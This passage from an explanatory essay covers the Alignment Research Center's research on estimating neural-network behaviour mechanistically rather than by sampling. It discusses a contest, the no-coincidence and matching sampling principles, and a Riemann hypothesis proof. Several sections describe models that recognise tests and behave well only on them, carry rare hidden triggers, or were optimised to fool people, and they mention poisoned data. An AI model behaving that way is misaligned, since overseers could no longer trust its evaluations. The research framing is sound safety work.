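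Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge used networks of width 256 with 32 layers, far deeper than those in the study. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the reference values came from a sampling budget about 15,000 times larger than the contestants'. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling.

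*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) replaces random sampling with a fixed set of inputs whose directions are spread very evenly around the sphere. It uses the same inputs for every network, whatever the weights. The method scored 4.2 times better than the organisers' random sampling on average over 50 networks. It works because averages over such directions are accurate for the kind of functions that random MLPs compute.

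*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), which a participant compiled with the help of a language model, is the fullest account of Phase 1. The best method it describes that builds on cumulant propagation alone, by a group called Team Puffi, cut the error of the order-3 algorithm by 77% at 32 layers but was still about eight times worse than using evenly spread inputs. The group also combined the two approaches by running the network on evenly spread inputs and using cumulants at the ninth layer to correct the result, which lowered the average squared error by 17.6%.

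That correction improved the estimate for 34 of 50 networks. It depends on 90 constants that the group fitted in advance. Such an estimator uses one network's weights, but substitutes averages from other networks for some of the missing information, which is reasonable as long as all the networks come from the same random procedure. The Alignment Research Center has told contestants that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants.

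The contest also gave contestants a reason to fit the particular networks they could see. In a forum thread, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant pointed to an entry that used the same number of operations on all the private networks but varying numbers on the public ones, which would be very unlikely by chance. An entry that stored the answers for 50 known networks would give excellent estimates for those networks but would have no way to estimate a new one.

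The public record of Phase 1 is incomplete in other ways. No published technique could explain the accuracy of two entries that a final rescoring removed from the top, and as of August the new leader had not published its method. The original forum post of *A technique census of Phase 1* cites a contestant who found 864 entries that scored better than their own, nearly all undocumented.

jamesrahenry measured the depth at which an analytic method becomes less accurate than plain random sampling. At width 64 this happened before 24 layers, and at width 1,024 only at 48 layers or more. The Phase 1 networks were almost exactly at the crossover for their width, with a median error ratio of 1.04. This fits the pattern Wu and colleagues found and suggests that evenly spread inputs won Phase 1 mostly by improving on random sampling.

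For Phase 2, AIcrowd switched to networks of width 1,024 with 16 layers, which it said would make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. One entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), takes 75% of its estimate from propagated covariances and 25% from sampling, and scored about 25% better than its baseline on 100 public networks. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and no final ranking seems to have appeared by early December.

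### Beating sampling without understanding the network

The contest is based on the hope that any method that beats sampling has used the network's structure. The Center's more general conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any computation with a random input, some mechanistic method estimates the average output at least as well as random sampling does. "Mechanistic" has only an informal definition, so nobody can yet state the principle as a mathematical problem.

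*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie et al., 2026) describes an attempt to get around this. With sampling, the squared error after N draws is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps the corresponding sum finite, which would make it slightly but strictly better than sampling. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with this formal property, hoping to find mechanistic ones. They found several such estimators, including one for the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula.

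An internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample, which Hilton and colleagues verified in the proof checker Lean. It disproves a version of the conjecture that counts the number of lookups an estimator makes, and it makes the main version very likely false. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires only that an estimator do as well as sampling.

Hilton and colleagues also point out that evenly spread inputs often beat random sampling in the same strict sense without being mechanistic. So a method can score well without revealing anything about how the network works. For safety purposes, evenly spread inputs share the main weakness of random ones, which is that the estimate is zero if no input in the set triggers the rare behaviour.

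### The step to trained networks

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) compares the research plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and following a network through training is the inductive step, which Hilton expects to be much harder. The results so far do not answer Matolcsi's 2025 objections about real prompts, because all the inputs are normally distributed random numbers.

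Evidence on trained networks is still limited. On Wu and Hilton's trained transformers, methods based on the presumption of independence did worse than methods that search for examples. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center reports progress on trained two-layer networks.

Wu and colleagues also trained a small network using cumulant propagation instead of samples. The network, of width 8, learned to imitate the outputs of a random network of width 16. At each step, the algorithm used both networks' weights to estimate the average difference between their outputs, and training adjusted the smaller network to reduce that estimate. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on random inputs with comparable computation.

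One possible reason is that the guarantees cover only random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as training begins. Another is that the error from ignored cumulants is not random, so it can push the weights in the same direction at every step, while the errors from random batches of inputs vary from batch to batch and partly cancel over hundreds of steps.

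## Networks selected by training

Small correlations that cancel in a random network can add up in a trained one. Suppose a network takes a thousand independent inputs, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes a thousand randomly weighted sums of them, each with a variance of about 1. The output is a weighted combination of these sums, and the squares of its weights add up to 1. If the sums were independent, the output would have a variance of about 1.

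The sums share their inputs, so any two typically have a correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative. If the final weights are also random, these correlations nearly cancel, and the output's variance stays within a few percent of 1. The output then exceeds 5 with a frequency of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, give or take a factor of two, which matches the estimate that presumes independence.

Suppose training sets the final weights to make the output vary as much as possible. The variance can then reach about 4, by a standard result about random matrices. At that variance, the output exceeds 5 on 0.6% of inputs, more than 20,000 times as often as the presumption predicts. The correlations between the sums are the same as before, but with these weights, the contributions of half a million of them to the variance add up.

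Drawing weights at random would practically never produce such a combination. Gradient descent, the usual training method, instead changes the weights in whatever direction improves the outputs, so if a dependence between activations improves them, training can keep strengthening it. The rarity of a dependence in the random class is therefore weak evidence about whether a trained network has it.

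An estimator that computes covariances from the weights would get this example right, but training can exploit higher-order relations in the same way. The Alignment Research Center has studied networks with a very wide random first layer and a trained second layer. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation, its method for random networks, to work there in general, because some second-layer weights make the high-order cumulants larger than the low-order ones that the method keeps. Its alternative writes the network's last sum as a polynomial in the inputs, with coefficients supplied from outside. The cumulants are then infinite series in those coefficients. In 2025, the Center could approximate the series by brute force only if the first layer was enormously wider than the input.

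### A reason for every large surprise

ARC's general answer is the no-coincidence principle. If something behaves in a way that a heuristic estimate makes very unlikely, there must be a structural reason. ARC applies this to a finite number of twin primes, to a random-looking circuit that returns its input unchanged, and to a neural network whose average output is many standard deviations from the estimate for random networks. Under the principle, a heuristic estimate can be wrong, but a better argument then explains the error. In the example above, a short argument is enough to correct the variance from 1 to 4, because the final weights point in the direction in which the sums vary most.

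This is close to Gowers's no-miracle principle, and just as hard to test without a definition of "reason". *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman of ARC, therefore proposes a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. A circuit on 3n bits counts as surprising if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, so the expected number that do is 2ⁿ. The chance that none do is about e to the power −2ⁿ, which for n = 10 is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

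According to the conjecture, a fast algorithm can read a circuit together with an explanation and accept or reject it. Every surprising circuit has a short explanation that makes the algorithm accept, while 99% of random circuits have no such explanation of any length. "Fast" and "short" mean at most polynomial in the size of the circuit. The explanation need not be a proof, because the algorithm may also accept some circuits that aren't surprising. If it accepted only surprising circuits, every surprising circuit would have a short proof that it is surprising, which few complexity theorists would expect.

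*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes replacing the circuits with random neural networks. This works only if a random network's outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, since otherwise large departures from the estimate would often occur for no special reason. Dunbar and Aaronson show that wide networks with suitably scaled weights meet this condition exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 on standard normal inputs.

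The usual activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0, fails this test. For two perpendicular inputs of equal length, the sums in the first layer are uncorrelated across random draws of the weights. But the activations are never negative, so the sums in the next layer have a correlation of 1/π, or about 0.32, and those in the layer after that about 0.49. Subtracting the mean, about 0.40, from each activation keeps the correlation at 0. The result gives a baseline against which a trained network's behaviour could count as surprising, but it doesn't show that the surprising networks have short explanations.

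### Matching sampling with the help of an explanation

The matching sampling principle, mentioned earlier in connection with the public contest, says what an explanation should make possible. Write M_θ(c, x) for the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a context that specifies which question to ask about the network. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For any weights θ, there is an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

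- G takes θ, π, c and ε, and runs in time of order Time(M_θ)/ε², the cost of running the network 1/ε² times;
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is no larger than that of 1/ε² random draws:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))];

- G is mechanistic.

The context prevents π from simply containing the answer, as it could if there were only one question. With many possible contexts, a π of limited length can't list all the answers, so it has to be useful for questions that nobody selected in advance.

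The Center gives an example of how an explanation helps an estimator. A circuit has 100 input bits, and a simple heuristic puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. One possible reason is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 settings. The explanation then only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. Nothing further explains the 49%, so the estimator computes it by running the circuit on all 1,024 settings.

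The estimator uses the explanation to account for structure and computing time to account for accidental details that have no structure. With time for 512 runs, it checks half of the settings and counts each of the others as 0.5. If the unchecked outputs are like coin flips, its typical error is 0.011, compared with 0.022 for ordinary sampling. With 1,024 runs, the estimator is exact, while sampling still has a typical error of 0.016.

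But matching sampling isn't enough for rare catastrophes. With a budget of 10,000 runs, an estimator can answer 0 for any frequency up to about one in 10,000 and still meet the error condition, because always guessing 0 beats sampling at frequencies that low. The Center hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network will do far better on highly structured ones, including trained networks. Examples like the three independent conditions make this hope reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the principle.

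An explanation also doesn't help anyone who can't find it. A second version of the principle, which the Center calls "train and explain", therefore adds an explaining algorithm E that works alongside the training algorithm T. Both start from the same random seed s, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data. T produces the weights, and E produces the explanation in at most a constant multiple of T's time. If explaining takes as much computation as training, the total doubles, which the Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

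The error condition in this version also averages over seeds, so it is a guarantee about the networks that a training procedure tends to produce, but a developer deploys only one of them. As with random weights, the guarantee does not identify the few runs with much larger errors.

### A hundred identical outputs

ARC usually explains "mechanistic" as never assuming that behaviour you haven't seen resembles behaviour you have seen. This rule also applies inside the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator can't assume that they are correlated on the rest. It can still examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't generalise from them.

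The earlier example of a hundred identical outputs shows how much less accurate this rule can make an estimate. Suppose the network reads 100 bits and returns +1 or −1, and the only available structural argument gives an average output of 0. If 100 random inputs all give +1, a sampler estimates the average as 1, while the mechanistic estimator returns 100/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

Random sampling is very well justified here. If the network returned +1 on less than 97% of inputs, the chance that a hundred random inputs would all give +1 would be less than 5%. This holds regardless of how the network works or who built it, even if it was designed to deceive, because the inputs are drawn at random after its weights are fixed.

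8 × 10⁻²⁹ is indefensible as a statement of belief. If the outputs were like fair coin flips, a hundred results of +1 would have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 8 × 10⁻³¹. After seeing them, even someone who initially gave the network only a one in a billion chance of always returning +1 should be practically certain that it nearly always does. The no-coincidence principle supports the same conclusion, since such a run must have a reason. The Alignment Research Center accepts that we can infer from sampling that a reason exists, but objects that we can't learn from sampling what the reason is. The refusal to generalise therefore makes sense only as a restriction on what may go into one particular estimate, and people who use the estimate should not apply that restriction to their own beliefs.

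ARC justifies the restriction on the grounds that gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. This kind of selection can make test results misleading. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate networks, each of which fails on 5% of inputs, and tests each on 100 inputs. About six will pass without a failure. If the developer picks one of those six and cites its perfect score, the usual calculation suggests a failure rate below 3%, although the true rate is still 5%.

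Fresh inputs fix that problem, so it isn't a reason to give up sampling, but two others remain. A network may misbehave on one input in 10¹², so we would see a few million good outputs whether or not it had the flaw. Or it may recognise tests and behave well on them, so the sampled outputs correctly represent the test distribution but are little evidence of how the network behaves in use. In both cases, the inference from the sampled inputs to the rest fails for the inputs that matter for safety.

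When a frequency is large enough to measure by sampling, though, the samples are worth using to test the explanation. If sampling gives 1 and the mechanistic estimate is nearly 0, the explanation has left out something important, which should be investigated. The Center draws the same conclusion whenever a mechanistic estimate does worse than sampling. This test is weakest for rare events, because an explanation that covers a network's ordinary behaviour but omits a trigger that occurs on one input in 10¹² will agree with every sample anyone can practically draw.

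### What a proof settles about the Liouville function

In Winer's example with the Liouville function λ (+1 for an even number of prime factors, −1 for an odd number), the structural estimate is good. The estimator also counts every value it hasn't calculated as 0 in this example.

Winer names two assumptions behind this. The first is that λ averages 0, which mathematicians proved long ago. *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture* (Wang and Yi, 2026) recalls that this is equivalent to the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate density of the primes. The second is that the values of λ at different numbers are subjectively uncorrelated, which Winer expected to follow from the Riemann hypothesis.

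On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI and written as 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked the result.

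What the theorem gives is the bound on the sum mentioned earlier. Stated exactly, for every δ > 0 there is a constant K such that

|λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(N)| ≤ K · N^(1/2 + δ) for all N.

*Improved bounds for the Fourier uniformity conjecture* (2026) describes this square-root bound as equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The bound is enough to justify Winer's estimator for large N. After the estimator has checked m values, its error is at most (|S| + m)/N, where S is the whole sum. This is small when m is small compared with N, whichever values were checked and however they relate to each other. The theorem doesn't specify K, so it gives no numerical bound on the error for N = 2³⁰.

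The bound does not imply that the values of λ are independent. Squaring the sum gives N plus the sum of the products λ(i)λ(j) over all ordered pairs of different numbers. The bound therefore forces these products to average nearly 0 over all pairs, but the values in particular kinds of pairs can still be strongly related. For example, the running total of the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, … never exceeds 1, yet each term determines the next.

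The Liouville function has exact relations of this kind. Doubling a number adds one prime factor, so λ(2i) = −λ(i) for every i. In ARC's example, someone learns that λ(991,332,184) is −1 and doesn't change their guess about any other value. But that number is divisible by 8, so its value also determines the values at its half, quarter and eighth, which are +1, −1 and +1. No theorem could show that all values are uncorrelated, because some of them are correlated. A gambler can therefore presume independence only for pairs without a known relation.

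Neighbouring numbers have no such obvious relation. In its simplest case, Chowla's conjecture is that λ(n)λ(n+1) averages 0 in the long run. Its general form covers products of any number of shifted values. OpenAI proved the case of two values in 2026. Lichtman (2026), in *Improved bounds for the binary Chowla conjecture*, then showed that the average over the first N numbers shrinks almost as fast as 1/ln N. The conjecture remains open for three or more values (Lichtman 2026), so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not settle it.

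Even for two values, the proved bound is much weaker than what we would expect from coin flips. At N = 2³⁰, where ln N is about 21, Lichtman's rate allows an average of about 0.05 if we ignore the unknown constant, while a billion independent coin flips would typically average about 0.00003. Estimating the average of λ(n)λ(n+1) up to 2³⁰ from a few values therefore still requires assuming much more than anyone has proved.

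The sum also differs from a sum of coin flips. In 1919, George Pólya conjectured that it is never positive from N = 2 onwards. The first exception is N = 906,150,257, not far below 2³⁰. The running total of a fair coin would avoid positive values for that long only about once in 38,000 tries. The reason is that a formula for the sum contains a term of about −0.68√N, which comes from the Riemann zeta function. At 2³⁰, this term lowers the average by only 0.00002, so Winer's estimate still holds. The example fits the no-coincidence principle well, but finding the reason took complex analysis.

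### Finding and trusting the explanation

For a neural network, an algorithm would have to find such reasons, and it may be unable to do so from the finished weights. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs, is possible. ARC acknowledges that mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case if a network's weights were obfuscated in this way. It proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights, before anything can disguise it. This would help with the function computed twice if the observer saw the second copy develop from the first.

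No one knows what form the record should take. ARC's best guess is some kind of compression. Its example is AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its weights. That description is very short, but using it means repeating all of the training, so ARC suggests adding longer programs that run faster. ARC hopes to describe unusual weights as typical draws from some narrower distribution. This is how the random formulas were handled, where a formula that never uses "not" was unusual among all formulas but ordinary among those without "not". The choice of class again determines the estimate, and for a trained network an algorithm would have to find the class.

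It's also hard to say how much an explanation should explain. A language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because of facts about France, and nobody will derive those facts by studying the weights. If a search for explanations stops at "the training data looked like that", it might also stop at "the model is honest whenever anyone asks" and miss a reason that matters. A search that always looks for deeper reasons could waste effort on ones the network never learned. For example, a model might have learned tide tables and the phases of the moon without any theory connecting them, in which case an explanation of the model doesn't need to include gravity.

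ARC replies by separating the network from the data. How often people ask for help with homework should be measured by sampling, because nothing has optimised the world to mislead us. The network's handling of those requests is a computation, which the estimator has to derive from the weights. For example, suppose inputs are normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which is really 0, and we want to know how often they exceed 3. The true frequency is 0.00135. Counting how many of 1,000 samples exceed 3 gives a typical error of 0.0012, nearly as large as the frequency. If we instead use the same samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the frequency from the normal curve, the typical error is 0.00014.

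The gain depends on the inputs actually being normally distributed. If one in a thousand came from another source and always exceeded 3, the calculated frequency would be about 40% too low, while sampling would not have this bias. ARC makes an exception for poisoned training data, and attackers who write prompts to break a model also optimise its inputs. In these cases, the distinction between a network shaped by training and inputs that nobody optimised no longer holds. The distinction still helps determine which facts may come from samples, but ARC has hardly begun to work out how to apply it to a model trained on human text.

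Some explanations may be impossible to check. The Alignment Research Center imagines a training algorithm that tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An observer who watched the search knows that the average is high but has no short proof of it. The explanation can only include this claim without proof, and the estimator has to use it unchecked. The Center accepts this because, in the train-and-explain version, the accuracy guarantee covers the explaining algorithm and the estimator together.

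Trust in the explanation matters because a search can find large deviations even where there is no structure. The most extreme of 2ᵏ random functions has an average about 1.2√k standard deviations from the mean, so a search over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates reaches about 37 standard deviations. If the explanation isn't trusted, the estimator needs extra time to offset that selection and compete with sampling. The Center estimates that this would multiply the computation by the length of θ, which is at least a trillion for a network with a trillion weights, and doesn't expect that to be feasible.

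There is little evidence that any of this will work for trained networks. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of identifying structure and passing it to an estimator, and that continued failure to find one would be a major warning sign.
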